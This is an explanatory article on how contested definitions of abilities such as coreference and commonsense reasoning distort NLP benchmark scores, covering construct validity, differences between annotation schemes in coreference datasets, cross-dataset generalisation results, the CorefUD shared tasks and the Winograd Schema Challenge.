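# Contested constructs in NLP evaluation: when one benchmark score mixes several definitions of an ability

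## What a contested construct is and what a benchmark score measures

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, compare their models mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule. Each item has a gold label, the answer that the benchmark's makers count as correct, and a model's score is usually the share of items on which its answer matches that label. The makers typically present the score as a measure of some ability, such as resolving coreference (working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing), drawing inferences, or reasoning. An ability like this is a construct, an abstract ability or property that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, like intelligence in psychology.

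Many constructs have no definition that nearly everyone accepts. In *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2024) call a construct contested when its definition is in dispute or when many definitions compete. Much of what people now test language models on is contested in this sense. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) lists "reasoning", "fairness" and "creativity" as targets with several reasonable definitions each. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks and judged nearly half of the definitions they found to be contested.

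### From construct to score

Turning an ability into a benchmark score takes several decisions, which Bean and colleagues illustrate with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the scoring rule is exact match with the stored answer. GSM8K's makers could also have given credit for the steps, as the makers of some other mathematics benchmarks do.

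Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide this path into four levels, adapting a scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The first level is the background concept, which is everything that people mean by a word like "reasoning". The second is the systematized concept, one explicit definition that also specifies which observable things count as evidence. The third is the instruments, such as scoring rules and annotation guidelines (written instructions for assigning gold labels), and the fourth is the measurements themselves. NLP researchers more often use the terms conceptualisation, for the definition that a benchmark's makers adopt, stated or not, and operationalisation, for the items, guidelines, labels, task format and scoring rule that turn that definition into a score.

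Porada and colleagues give an example of how a definition can affect a benchmark score. Researcher A defines coreference as a relation between noun phrases only and has crowdworkers label a dataset accordingly. Researcher B also includes verb phrases. In the sentence "Sales fell in March, and the fall alarmed investors," "fell" and "the fall" refer to the same event under B's definition, so a model that links them is right, but under A's definition the link is an error. A model trained on A's data and tested on B's will therefore lose points here, and whoever runs the test may conclude that the model generalises badly.

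A and B each have a definition, but Wallach and colleagues think that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, whose makers gave only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers then had to rely on their own understanding of the word, for instance when deciding whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. If they differed on that point, a single dataset contains labels based on more than one definition, and readers can't tell from the labels which definition was used for each item.

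### Gallie's endless disputes

The idea of an essentially contested concept comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) compares two disagreements about a picture. If one person says it is painted in oils and another says tempera, they still agree about what "painted in oils" means. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may well disagree about the proper use of "work of art". Gallie thought that for some concepts, no argument can settle the second kind of disagreement, even though each side has good arguments and evidence.

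His main illustration is an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. There are no points, judges or seasons; the champions are whoever plays the game best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters hold that theirs are the true champions. From this he draws five conditions:

- The concept credits a valued achievement (his word is "appraisive").
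- The achievement has several parts.
- People can rank those parts differently without absurdity.
- The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
- Each party knows that others contest its usage, and defends that usage against theirs.

Gallie then objects to his own account that the teams may be playing different games under one name, so that once "fast bowling" and "straight bowling" have separate names, there is nothing left to dispute. He answers by adding two conditions, without which the concept may simply be confused. All parties must trace their usage back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves on the exemplar's achievement.

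NLP researchers use the phrase more loosely than Gallie did. Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, call a construct essentially contested when people generally grasp its significance but often disagree about what it looks like. By Gallie's criteria, democracy qualifies but coreference probably doesn't, since linking "she" to "Maria" is hardly an achievement in his sense. "Reasoning" and "understanding" are closer, because saying that a model has them is partly praise. Separate names may settle a disagreement between two definitions of coreference that share a name by accident, but people who gave rival ideas of fairness separate names would still argue about which one should count. A score that mixes definitions is equally hard to interpret in both cases, so the looser sense is good enough for discussing benchmarks.

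### What the social sciences had worked out

Social scientists have long had to measure disputed constructs such as ideology, democracy and socioeconomic status. Their method, measurement modelling, is to specify how a construct relates to things they can observe, and then test the assumptions behind that relationship. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued in *Measurement and Fairness* that computer science largely lacked this method and needed it.

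They start with height. If $h$ is a person's true height, the $n$-th reading from a ruler is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error of that reading. As long as the errors average zero, the mean of many readings converges on $h$. But does height include shoes? Jacobs and Wallach point out that the answer depends on the purpose. Suppose that nobody settles it, and that a third of the readings include soles three centimetres thick. The mean then converges on $h$ plus one centimetre, which is the person's height with shoes on neither definition, and taking more readings only fixes the wrong number more precisely. Random error averages out, and a mixture of definitions does not.

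Their larger case is COMPAS, software that courts in the United States use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a high-risk score corresponded to the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Later papers proved that no such system can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were disputing what fairness is, although they argued in formulas. That seems right, and it means more accurate risk scores would not have settled the dispute.

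Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. It comes in degrees, and Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven aspects. Three of them matter most for contested constructs, and socioeconomic status can illustrate all three:

- **Content validity** is the degree to which the operationalisation covers the substance of the construct. Income alone covers socioeconomic status badly, because it puts a wealthy artist with low earnings near the bottom.
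- **Convergent validity** is the degree to which measures of the same construct agree. One would compare the income measure with an established index that also counts wealth, education and occupation.
- **Discriminant validity** is the degree to which measures of different constructs can be told apart. If the status measure correlated perfectly with gender, it would look like a measure of gender.

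Contestedness is a matter of content validity, since one operationalisation can hardly capture several conflicting definitions. In some traditions, researchers must therefore agree on a single definition before they measure anything. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which definition they are using, which is more workable if the alternative is never to measure fairness at all.

Convergent validity, the agreement between measures of the same construct, is hard to interpret when the construct is contested. When two measures built on the same definition disagree, at least one of the instruments is faulty. When the definitions differ, Wallach and colleagues warn that the cause may lie in the definitions, the instruments or both, and the low correlation alone isn't enough to determine which. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*,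 adds that a measurement may conflate distinct constructs when there are several definitions or the definitions are only implicit. Agreement isn't conclusive either, since two risk scores that both use arrests as a proxy for crimes will agree well and share the same fault.

### Disagreeing about the task or about the measurement

Subramonian and colleagues applied this distinction to NLP benchmarks. Their taxonomy separates disagreement about how to conceptualise a task from disagreement about how to measure performance on it.

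They trace the conceptual kind to three sources. First, people differ over which capabilities a task involves. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, MNLI's creators thought that inference should extend across genres of text and criticized the earlier SNLI benchmark for using only one. Second, people differ over what counts as a correct performance, including both the answers a model gives and the methods it may use. Third, a task can rely on a contested concept. Sentiment analysis, for example, assumes that sentiment has a clear definition and that readers can recover it from text alone.

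In an operationalisation disagreement, critics accept the benchmark makers' conceptualisation but object to the format, data or metric. For example, researchers who agree that a translation metric should track human judgement can reject BLEU, a standard automatic metric, because it tracks that judgement poorly. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that the line between disagreements over operationalisation and conceptualisation is blurry, because papers seldom spell out a conceptualisation in full. A rough test is whether the critic would be satisfied by a benchmark that perfectly implemented the makers' definition. Benchmarks can also change how people define an ability. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that the question-answering benchmark SQuAD shifted what practitioners meant by question answering from open-ended search towards reading comprehension.

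They surveyed 46 practitioners, 32 of whom described themselves as academic researchers, about eight tasks: sentiment analysis, natural language inference, question answering, summarisation, machine translation, named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations), coreference resolution and dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words). Participants rated each task they were familiar with on how well defined it was, from 1 (people understand its objective differently) to 6 (the community articulates and understands its objective clearly and consistently). No task got a 6 from everyone. Participants rated natural language inference and sentiment analysis among the least clearly defined, with ratings from 2 to 6, and rated coreference resolution and machine translation comparatively well.

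Participants also rated the common formats, datasets and metrics. Tasks with clearer definitions tended to get better ratings for their benchmarks, as one would expect if conceptual disagreement affects judgements of quality. Translation was an exception, with a clear definition but poorly rated metrics, which is decent evidence that the two kinds of disagreement can occur separately.

The sample is small and mostly academic, and few ratings fell below 4. The bigger limitation is that the survey recorded how clear participants found a construct but not how they defined it, because Subramonian and colleagues saw no feasible way to compare definitions quantitatively. This matters particularly for coreference, since Porada and colleagues cite complaints going back to the 1990s that people use the word for different things. People who disagree about its meaning could still all rate it as clear.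 For example, someone who has spent years with one dataset may have a clear idea of coreference that matches that dataset's definition.

### A hundred items and two definitions

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 items, two definitions of the construct, A and B, give the same answer on 80 items and different answers on 20. The annotation guidelines don't specify which definition to use, and the annotators followed A on 12 of the disputed items and B on the other 8.

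A model that follows A perfectly gets the 80 agreed items and 12 of the disputed ones right, so it scores 80 + 12 = 92. One that follows B perfectly scores 80 + 8 = 88. A third model follows A but gets 5 of the agreed items wrong, so it scores 75 + 12 = 87.

| Model | Mixed labels | All labels by A | All labels by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A perfectly | 92 | 100 | 80 |
| Follows B perfectly | 88 | 80 | 100 |
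| Follows A, errs on 5 agreed items | 87 | 95 | 75 |

The third model ranks just below the B model on the mixed benchmark, but it is far better at the ability that A describes, scoring 95 to the B model's 80. The same reversal occurs with any number of errors from 5 to 19.

The table shows that a blended score need not put models in a sensible order. Wallach and colleagues report hearing the defence that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", and the table counts against one possible version of it, that the scores rank models sensibly even if their exact meaning is unclear. The order can also change between benchmarks of the same name. If a second team's annotators had settled the 20 items the other way round, 8 by A and 12 by B, the first two models would swap scores. A model that applies either definition consistently cannot reach 100. Only a model that reproduces the annotators'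 choice on each item could, and it might learn some of those choices from training on labels by the same annotators.

All of this can happen even in a dataset without label noise, data contamination or shortcuts. Label noise means that some gold labels are wrong under both A and B. Data contamination means that test items are in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues note that this risk rises when dataset makers reuse existing material. A shortcut is a surface pattern in the items, such as a word that happens to appear with one label, that lets a model reach the gold answer without having the ability under either definition.

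## What counts as coreference

In "Robert lost his keys, and the poor man searched for an hour before he found them", four expressions refer to Robert ("Robert", "his", "the poor man" and "he") and two refer to the keys ("his keys" and "them"). NLP researchers call such expressions mentions. A coreference resolution system finds the mentions in a text and sorts them into clusters, one for each person, thing or event the text refers to. Researchers have used coreference resolution to test language understanding since the 1960s. According to Porada, the traditional argument is that a reader who can't tell what a pronoun refers to can hardly have understood the text.

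The practitioners whom Subramonian and colleagues surveyed thought coreference was comparatively well defined, perhaps because simple cases like Robert and his keys are uncontroversial. People disagree about less clear cases. Most datasets aim at identity coreference, in which two mentions refer to the same entity, and their makers have to distinguish it from several similar relations. In "I liked the house, but the door stuck", the door is part of the house but is not the house itself (bridging). In "Ana met Ben, and they left", "they" refers to two people whom the text introduced separately (a split antecedent). In "The landlord raised the rent. That annoyed everyone", "that" refers to what a whole sentence describes (discourse deixis). Porada and colleagues note that some researchers call these relations coreference too.

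### From a few entity types to almost any noun phrase

The first standard tests came from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) in the 1990s and then the Automatic Content Extraction programme (ACE). Both were series of shared tasks, competitions in which every team runs its system on the same data. According to Porada, the organisers of both restricted annotation to a fixed set of entity types. ACE annotators, for instance, marked only people, organisations, geopolitical entities, facilities and locations. One stated reason was that a narrow scope excluded the most disputed cases.

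The OntoNotes project dropped that restriction. Its annotators marked coreference between almost any noun phrases and some verb phrases, and the organisers of two further shared tasks, in 2011 and 2012, adopted these annotations. OntoNotes became the default dataset for training and testing coreference systems, so many people came to define the task by its rules.

Researchers complained about the word "coreference" in the 1990s, including Massimo Poesio and colleagues, who were designing an annotation scheme for dialogue in 1999. Marta Recasens and colleagues later questioned whether identity is a yes-or-no matter and proposed a typology of near-identity relations. Suppose a band broke up in 1980, and a band with the same name but none of the old members tours today. An annotator who can only link or not link the two mentions of "the band" has to decide whether they refer to one entity, and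 two careful annotators may well disagree.

In 2017 the workshop series *Coreference Resolution Beyond OntoNotes* was trying to move the field away from its default dataset. Five years later Amir Zeldes, who created another of the corpora in this dispute, still asked in the title of an opinion piece, "Can we fix the scope for coreference?" Porada counts both Recasens and Zeldes among the researchers who have called on evaluators to say more clearly what their tests cover.

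### Six constructions in three datasets

Porada and colleagues compared the annotation rules of three large English datasets, using the datasets' papers and guidelines. The datasets were OntoNotes; PreCo, annotated by trained university students; and Phrase Detectives, labeled mostly by players of the online game of the same name. The rules in the table come from that comparison, but the example sentences are new.

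| Construction | Example | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic nouns | "*Dogs* bark. *Dogs* also bite." | Only with a pronoun or definite noun phrase, or in a headline | Coreference | Coreference |
| Verb phrases | "Rents *rose*. *The rise* hurt students." | Coreference, marked on the head verb only | Not annotated | Not annotated |
| Appositives | "*Ana*, *the mayor*, resigned." | Annotated, but not as coreference | Coreference, with the whole phrase as a third mention | Annotated, but not as coreference |
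| Copular predicates | "*Ana* is *the mayor*." | Not annotated | Coreference | Annotated, but not as coreference |
| Nested mentions | "*He himself* signed it." | Only the larger mention if both share a head; none inside proper names | Both mentions | Allowed, also inside proper names |
| Compound modifiers | "*Oil* prices fell as *oil* flooded the market." | Only proper names, with some exceptions | Coreference | No explicit restriction |

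Most of these cases can be argued either way, including the copular predicate, a phrase that a form of "be" connects to its subject. In "Ana is the mayor", the argument for linking "Ana" and "the mayor" is that both phrases pick out one person, and a program needs the link to answer "What happened to the mayor?" The argument against is that "the mayor" describes Ana here and doesn't refer to anyone. Linking can also put two people in one cluster, because clusters are transitive. In "Ana was the mayor until May, and now Ben is the mayor", this happens if an annotator links each person to the office and the two mentions of the office to each other.

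Generic nouns raise a different problem. In one PreCo passage, melting permafrost can destroy trees, and trees fall into holes in the ground and die. If "trees" refers to a kind of plant, both mentions refer to the same kind. If it refers to particular trees, there is no reason to think they are the same ones. PreCo's annotators linked the two mentions. A model trained on OntoNotes did not link them, which was correct under the OntoNotes annotation rules.

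Porada and colleagues class the first four differences as differences in how coreference is defined and the last two as differences in how it is annotated, but they concede that the documentation rarely distinguishes definition from annotation. OntoNotes annotators mark only the head of a verb phrase, even when a later noun refers to the whole phrase. This rule is practical, since annotators agree more often on one word than on the boundaries of a phrase. Compound modifiers are harder to classify. A rule against linking the "oil" in "oil prices" could be a convenience for annotators or a claim that the word doesn't refer to oil there. PreCo's makers haven't published their guidelines, so outsiders can't check which kind of rule they used, and Porada and colleagues had to reconstruct the definition from the PreCo paper and data.

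### Scoring "Ana is the mayor"

Systems seldom reproduce a gold cluster exactly, so coreference metrics give partial credit. B-cubed, which Amit Bagga and Breck Baldwin introduced in 1998, does this mention by mention. Let $M$ be the set of mentions in the gold labels and $M'$ the set of mentions in the system's output. For a mention $s$, let $G_s$ be the gold cluster that contains it and $O_s$ the output cluster that contains it, with either one empty if $s$ is missing there. Recall and precision are then

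$$R = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{s \in M} \frac{|G_s \cap O_s|}{|G_s|}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|M'|} \sum_{s \in M'} \frac{|G_s \cap O_s|}{|O_s|}.$$

Recall is the average share of a gold mention's cluster that the system recovered. Precision is the average share of an output mention's cluster that belongs there. The final score, F1, is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

Suppose the text is "Ana is the mayor. She resigned." and a system outputs the single cluster {Ana, She}. If copular predicates don't corefer, the gold cluster is also {Ana, She}, and recall, precision and F1 are all 1.0.

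If they do corefer, the gold cluster is {Ana, the mayor, She}. The system recovered two of the three members for "Ana", two of three for "She", and none for "the mayor", which it left out. So

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3} + 0\right) = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44.$$

Precision is 1.0, because everything in the output cluster belongs there, and F1 is about 0.62. A system that outputs all three mentions when the gold cluster has only two also scores about 0.62, because its precision is low. The size of the penalty depends on the metric. With MUC, which counts links between mentions, the output {Ana, She} scores 0.67 under the wider definition. Many papers report the CoNLL score, the average of B-cubed, MUC and a third metric called CEAF.

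To find out which types of mention lower a model's score, Porada and colleagues also computed B-cubed for one type of mention at a time. This is a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a separate score for each type of item instead of a single total. The formula stays the same, but recall averages only over gold mentions of the type and precision only over output mentions of the type. Under the wider definition, "Ana" and "the mayor" are both copular mentions, and the system's recall on them is one third. Its output contains no copular pair, so there are no mentions to average for precision, and F1 is zero. A system that never links copular predicates therefore has an F1 of zero on them wherever the annotators link them, however well it handles pronouns.

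### Three training sets and seven test sets

Researchers often test a coreference model on several datasets to see how well it generalises. Porada and colleagues ran such a test on seven English datasets. Earlier work had used each of these datasets, or one much like it, for multi-dataset comparisons.

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | News, conversations, web, Bible | Experts | 1.6 million |
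| PreCo | English exams | Trained students | 12.5 million |
| Phrase Detectives | Wikipedia, fiction, technical text | Game players (training set), experts (test set) | 1.3 million |
| OntoGUM | Mixed genres | Linguistics students, then conversion rules | 0.2 million |
| LitBank | English literature | Experts | 0.2 million |
| ARRAU | News and conversations | Experts | 0.35 million |
| MMC | Television transcripts | Crowdworkers (training set), experts (test set) | 0.3 million |

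Porada and colleagues used two of the best systems of the time. LinkAppend is a language model with 13 billion parameters that builds clusters step by step as it processes the text. They used the version that its developers had already trained on OntoNotes. LingMess is a smaller system that scores pairs of mentions. They trained it separately on OntoNotes, PreCo and Phrase Detectives, which produced three models with the same architecture but different training labels.

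A model's in-domain score is its score on the dataset it was trained on, and its out-of-domain score is its score on a different one. With $f(X)$ for the score on the in-domain dataset and $f(\hat{X})$ for the score on another, the aggregate generalisation gap is

$$\text{AGG} = |f(X) - f(\hat{X})|,$$

and the type generalisation gap is the same difference for mentions of one type $t$:

$$\text{TGG} = |f(X_t) - f(\hat{X}_t)|.$$

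If the model were simply worse on unfamiliar text, we would expect the type gap and the aggregate gap to be similar in size. A type gap far above the aggregate gap suggests a cause particular to that type. As written, the formulas compare one model's results on two datasets. Porada and colleagues instead tabulate gaps between two models on one test set, one of which is always LingMess trained on OntoNotes. Their comparison has the advantage that both models are tested on the same text.

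They studied four types: nested, generic, compound and copular mentions. These are the B-cubed F1 scores of the three LingMess models on PreCo's test set:

| Mentions in PreCo | Number | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo | Trained on Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,983 | 64.2 | 76.3 | 47.3 |
| Copular | 1,410 | 0.8 | 63.7 | 0.0 |
| Generic | 3,520 | 12.0 | 70.5 | 50.9 |
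| Compound | 2,163 | 5.0 | 77.1 | 0.0 |
| Nested | 1,760 | 11.6 | 55.9 | 0.5 |

The overall gap between the OntoNotes-trained and PreCo-trained models is 12.1 points. The gap is 62.9 points for copular mentions, 58.5 for generics, 72.1 for compounds and 44.3 for nested mentions. Together these four types make up about a third of PreCo's mentions, so they strongly affect the overall gap. Porada and colleagues don't report a score on the other two thirds. That score would show how much of the 12.1-point gap remains without the disputed types.

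Two patterns in the results suggest that the OntoNotes-trained model's low score on generics doesn't mean it is bad at them. First, the Phrase Detectives model scores much lower overall (47.3 against 64.2) but much higher on generics (50.9 against 12.0). The same happens on ARRAU and MMC, where the OntoNotes-trained model is again well ahead overall but the Phrase Detectives model does better on generics (40.2 against 7.3 on ARRAU, 34.8 against 16.6 on MMC). Generic nouns can corefer freely in Phrase Detectives but mostly can't in OntoNotes, and it's hard to see what else would make the weaker model so much better at this one type.

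The second pattern appears when the PreCo-trained model is tested on OntoNotes. Its F1 on generics is 14.0, against 54.1 for the OntoNotes-trained model. It finds slightly more of the annotated generic links than the other model does, with a recall of 52.9 against 47.0, but it adds so many others that its precision drops to 8.1. Compounds look similar, with a recall of 73.5 and a precision of 14.3. The OntoNotes test set has 12 copular mentions, and the PreCo-trained model outputs 1,158. These results are what one would expect from a model that has learned PreCo's definition of coreference.

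Verb phrases follow the same pattern. Annotators for PreCo and Phrase Detectives don't mark them, and the models trained on those datasets never link one in the OntoNotes test set. The OntoNotes-trained model does, but with a recall of only 15.2, so even a model with the right definition can do poorly on the cases that definition covers.

The Phrase Detectives results suggest that the label "in-domain" can mislead. On the Phrase Detectives test set, the model trained on Phrase Detectives scores 36.8, while the one trained on OntoNotes scores 69.8. The reason may be that game players produced the training labels and experts produced the test labels. For example, the Phrase Detectives model scores 0.0 on the test set's 127 compound mentions, perhaps because it saw hardly any in training. The dataset's makers had one definition of coreference but applied it in two ways, so this looks like a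 flaw in the operationalisation.

### OntoGUM as a control

If differences in definition were the whole explanation, scores should hold up on a new dataset with the same definition. OntoGUM comes close to providing that test. It is a version of GUM, the corpus Zeldes created, with annotations converted to the OntoNotes guidelines using fixed rules and syntactic analyses.

Scores drop even where the definition is supposed to be the same. LingMess, trained on OntoNotes, falls from 79.5 on OntoNotes to 65.7 on OntoGUM, and LinkAppend falls from 82.6 to 69.9. LingMess's loss of 13.8 points on OntoGUM is close to its loss of 15.3 on PreCo, where the definition differs. From these totals alone, one could conclude that definitions hardly matter.

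The scores by type are less clear-cut than on PreCo. LingMess falls from 54.1 to 20.4 on generics and from 81.0 to 47.5 on compounds, so it would probably have lost some accuracy on these types on PreCo even if the definitions had matched. LinkAppend does better, with 40.8 on generics and 58.1 on compounds. On compounds, both models still score well above the 5.0 that LingMess gets on PreCo.

One likely cause of the drop is unfamiliar text, since OntoGUM includes genres such as web forums and video blogs. Another is how its makers applied the guidelines. In "a station all its own", the word "its" refers to the station and is also part of the phrase describing it. Linguists call this an i-within-i construction, and OntoGUM's makers removed such links. Porada and colleagues found that many of the nested mentions that models wrongly predicted in OntoGUM were of this kind. This explanation is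 plausible but rests on reading examples, because OntoGUM's test set has only two annotated nested mentions, too few for a meaningful score.

OntoGUM and OntoNotes may not define coreference the same way. In one chapter of his thesis, Porada treats them as sharing a definition, but in a later chapter he lists OntoGUM among datasets with subtly different conceptualisations. A rule that deletes a class of links can reasonably be seen as either keeping the definition or changing it.

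### When the ranking changes

The ranking of LinkAppend and the OntoNotes-trained LingMess depends on the benchmark. Porada and colleagues compared the two models' CoNLL scores on five out-of-domain test sets. LinkAppend scored higher on four, but LingMess scored higher on LitBank, 65.5 to 64.3.

They suggest this is because LingMess predicts fewer mentions. LitBank's annotators marked only pronouns and noun phrases for people, facilities, geopolitical entities, locations, vehicles and organisations. In "She drew the sword. The sword was rusty", a system that links the two swords is right by almost anyone's definition of coreference, but a sword is in none of those categories, so the link lowers its precision. A system that predicts fewer mentions and misses the swords is not penalised. On the other test sets, the same omission lowers its recall.

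If that's correct, LingMess came out ahead on LitBank partly because it is worse at finding mentions. But nobody has tested this explanation. The difference is 1.2 points and LitBank's test set has ten documents, so chance could also have produced the reversal.

Porada found another reason to distrust rankings when he compared coreference systems that used the same pretrained language model. The gap between a five-year-old design and the most recent ones shrank to less than a point of F1, and the old design did better on unfamiliar genres. Much of the progress that papers had credited to better coreference methods may have come from better language models. This problem of discriminant validity would remain even if everyone agreed on what coreference is.

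### How far the evidence goes

Porada and colleagues claim only that differences in definition correlate with losses in score. PreCo and OntoNotes also differ in genre, size and annotators, and any of these could contribute to the losses. A cleaner experiment would label the same texts under two definitions and change nothing else. The precision and recall figures make the definitional explanation much more convincing than the drops in F1 do, but they don't show how much of the loss it accounts for.

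Some of their results also rest on very few mentions. The Phrase Detectives and LitBank test sets each have ten copular mentions. MMC has seven compound mentions, and the Phrase Detectives model scores 100.0 on them but 0.0 on compounds everywhere else. Porada and colleagues tested whether the gaps for individual types were significantly larger than the aggregate gaps, but they used a fairly lenient significance threshold of 0.1. The PreCo figures are much more reliable because they rest on more than a thousand mentions of each type.

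The types are approximations. An automatic parser identified them in most of the datasets, and parsers make mistakes. Following the OntoNotes guidelines, the paper counts any noun phrase with "a" or "an", and any plural without an article, as "generic". One of its examples describes a couple who "had a farm" when they were first married, which surely refers to a particular farm. So the scores for generics also cover many ordinary indefinite noun phrases.

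Porada and colleagues are also inconsistent about copular predicates. In discussing the results, they write as if Phrase Detectives' annotators counted these as coreference, but their comparison of the guidelines and their appendix both list them as a separate relation. The Phrase Detectives model's score of 0.0 on PreCo's 1,410 copular mentions is consistent with copular predicates being a separate relation.

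In his thesis, Porada concludes that a poor out-of-domain score may reflect the definition a model was trained on rather than a weakness in its grasp of language. Raising in-domain scores further will therefore do little for generalisation across datasets with different definitions of coreference. He doesn't think researchers can solve this by keeping only the relations that every dataset includes, because someone still has to define the construct, and the boundaries of some phenomena are unclear. He also declines to call any evaluation simply valid or invalid, which seems wise given how much of the OntoGUM drop is still unexplained.

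### One format for many corpora

Another response is to bring existing corpora together. CorefUD, a collection led by researchers in Prague, puts coreference datasets into a common format built on Universal Dependencies, a standard for grammatical annotation. Version 1.4 has 29 public datasets in 19 languages. CorefUD's scoring program extends one from Universal Anaphora, a related effort to standardise coreference annotation and scoring.

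A shared format makes it much easier to train and test one system on all the corpora, but they still define coreference differently. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* that the conversion is meant to isolate identity coreference while keeping the original annotations largely as they were. Some corpora include references to events and others don't. The Hindi corpus often has parts and wholes in the same cluster as identical entities, and the conversion leaves them there. The collection also includes LitBank, with its six categories.

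Other differences concern measurement. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, mention corpora in which annotators looked for links only within 13 sentences, or only within blocks of 50. These limits exist because long documents are hard to annotate, and they don't reflect a different definition of coreference. The new Latin corpus, where the baseline system scored 6.8, was affected by an error. The organisers found that their converter had ignored one of the two ways in which the corpus records coreference, and after they fixed it the baseline reached 37 in a preliminary run. A mistake like this can be corrected when the definition is agreed, but the Hindi clusters need a decision about what to count.

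The shared tasks on CorefUD are also the best recent evidence of how well language models do on coreference. The scores below are CoNLL F1, averaged over the datasets. The data changed between the two years, so comparisons within a year are more reliable than comparisons between years.

| System | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialised system (CorPipe) | 75.84 | 77.11 |
| Best fine-tuned large language model | 62.96 | 74.32 |
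| Best large language model with prompting only | 61.74 | 46.19 |
| Baseline | 56.01 | 54.54 |

Fine-tuned language models, which get further training on the task, went from almost 13 points behind CorPipe to less than 3. The 2026 system that came closest was a version of Google's Gemma model. The system's developer first trained it on all the datasets together, then gave each dataset its own small set of extra weights to handle differences between annotation guidelines. The 74.32 is therefore the score of a system that can switch conventions between corpora. CorPipe gets no explicit signal about which dataset a text comes from, but most of the languages have only one dataset in the collection, so the language alone is often enough to identify the guidelines.

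The scoring rule also affects how systems rank. The official score counts a mention as found if the system identifies its head word, such as "mayor" in "the mayor of the town". The Gemma system outputs only head words. When Novák and colleagues required the exact phrase, its score fell from 74.32 to 41.83, while another fine-tuned model, which outputs whole phrases, fell only from 68.69 to 65.30 and overtook it. The ranking also depends on whether the scorer counts entities that a text mentions only once. One specialised system beats another by 67.56 to 67.00 when these entities are left out, but loses by almost ten points when they are included. Whether to require the exact phrase is mostly a question of how to record a mention, but whether to count single mentions is closer to a question of definition, since a single mention has nothing to corefer with.

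Prompted models, which get instructions and a few examples but no further training, struggle most with unstated conventions. In 2025 Novák and colleagues suggested that language models did poorly on coreference partly because the data is heterogeneous, and noted that public chatbots seem to handle coreference well in everyday use. Porada describes similar findings by Yujian Gan and colleagues, who checked the output of prompted models by hand in 2024. The models often appeared to resolve references correctly despite their low benchmark scores.

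The only prompted entry in 2026 used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with detailed annotation advice and, for nearly every corpus, three examples. It scored 46.19, below the baseline. Stronger models have come out since, so this score is not an upper limit for prompting. Much of the loss came before clustering, because Haiku found the heads of only 54 per cent of the gold mentions, against 87 per cent for CorPipe. Haiku may simply have missed some mentions in long documents. But the guidelines also differ most on which phrases to mark, and three examples can't convey every rule in an annotation manual.

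## Whether Winograd schemas test pronoun resolution or common sense

Prompted language models did badly on the CorefUD corpora, but by 2019 language models had come close to human accuracy on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a famous set of pronoun problems. The challenge consists of pairs of sentences modelled on an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. One sentence of his pair is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The other replaces "feared" with "advocated".

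In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Grammar can't account for the change, because the two sentences have the same structure. Readers seem to rely on knowing that officials have a reason to refuse a permit if they fear violence or if the applicants advocate it.

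The AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. He wanted a test that was easy to score and hard to pass with tricks. A program gets one sentence from a pair and chooses between two candidates for the pronoun. Guessing yields 50 per cent on average, and so does any rule that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences. For instance, a program that always picks the nearest noun would get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong.

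Levesque also ruled out pairs that could be solved with easier clues. In a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, the pronoun can't mean the pills. In one about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can pick the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Ernest Davis, who developed the challenge with Levesque and Leora Morgenstern, wrote most of the schemas. Researchers usually report results on WSC273, a version with 273 sentences.

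### One set of items, two constructs

A high score on Winograd schemas could mean that a program is good at resolving hard pronouns, or that it has common sense and the pronouns are just a convenient way to test it. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, endorse both readings in consecutive paragraphs. They first write that the point is to test programs that supposedly resolve pronouns, then that pronoun resolution was "intended to be a surrogate for commonsense reasoning".

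The readings place different demands on the test. Kocijan and colleagues point out that 100 schemas are plenty to distinguish a program that scores 50 per cent from people who score 95. But they can't cover common sense. For example, the collection has only one schema that requires reasoning about other people's beliefs, and none about ethics.

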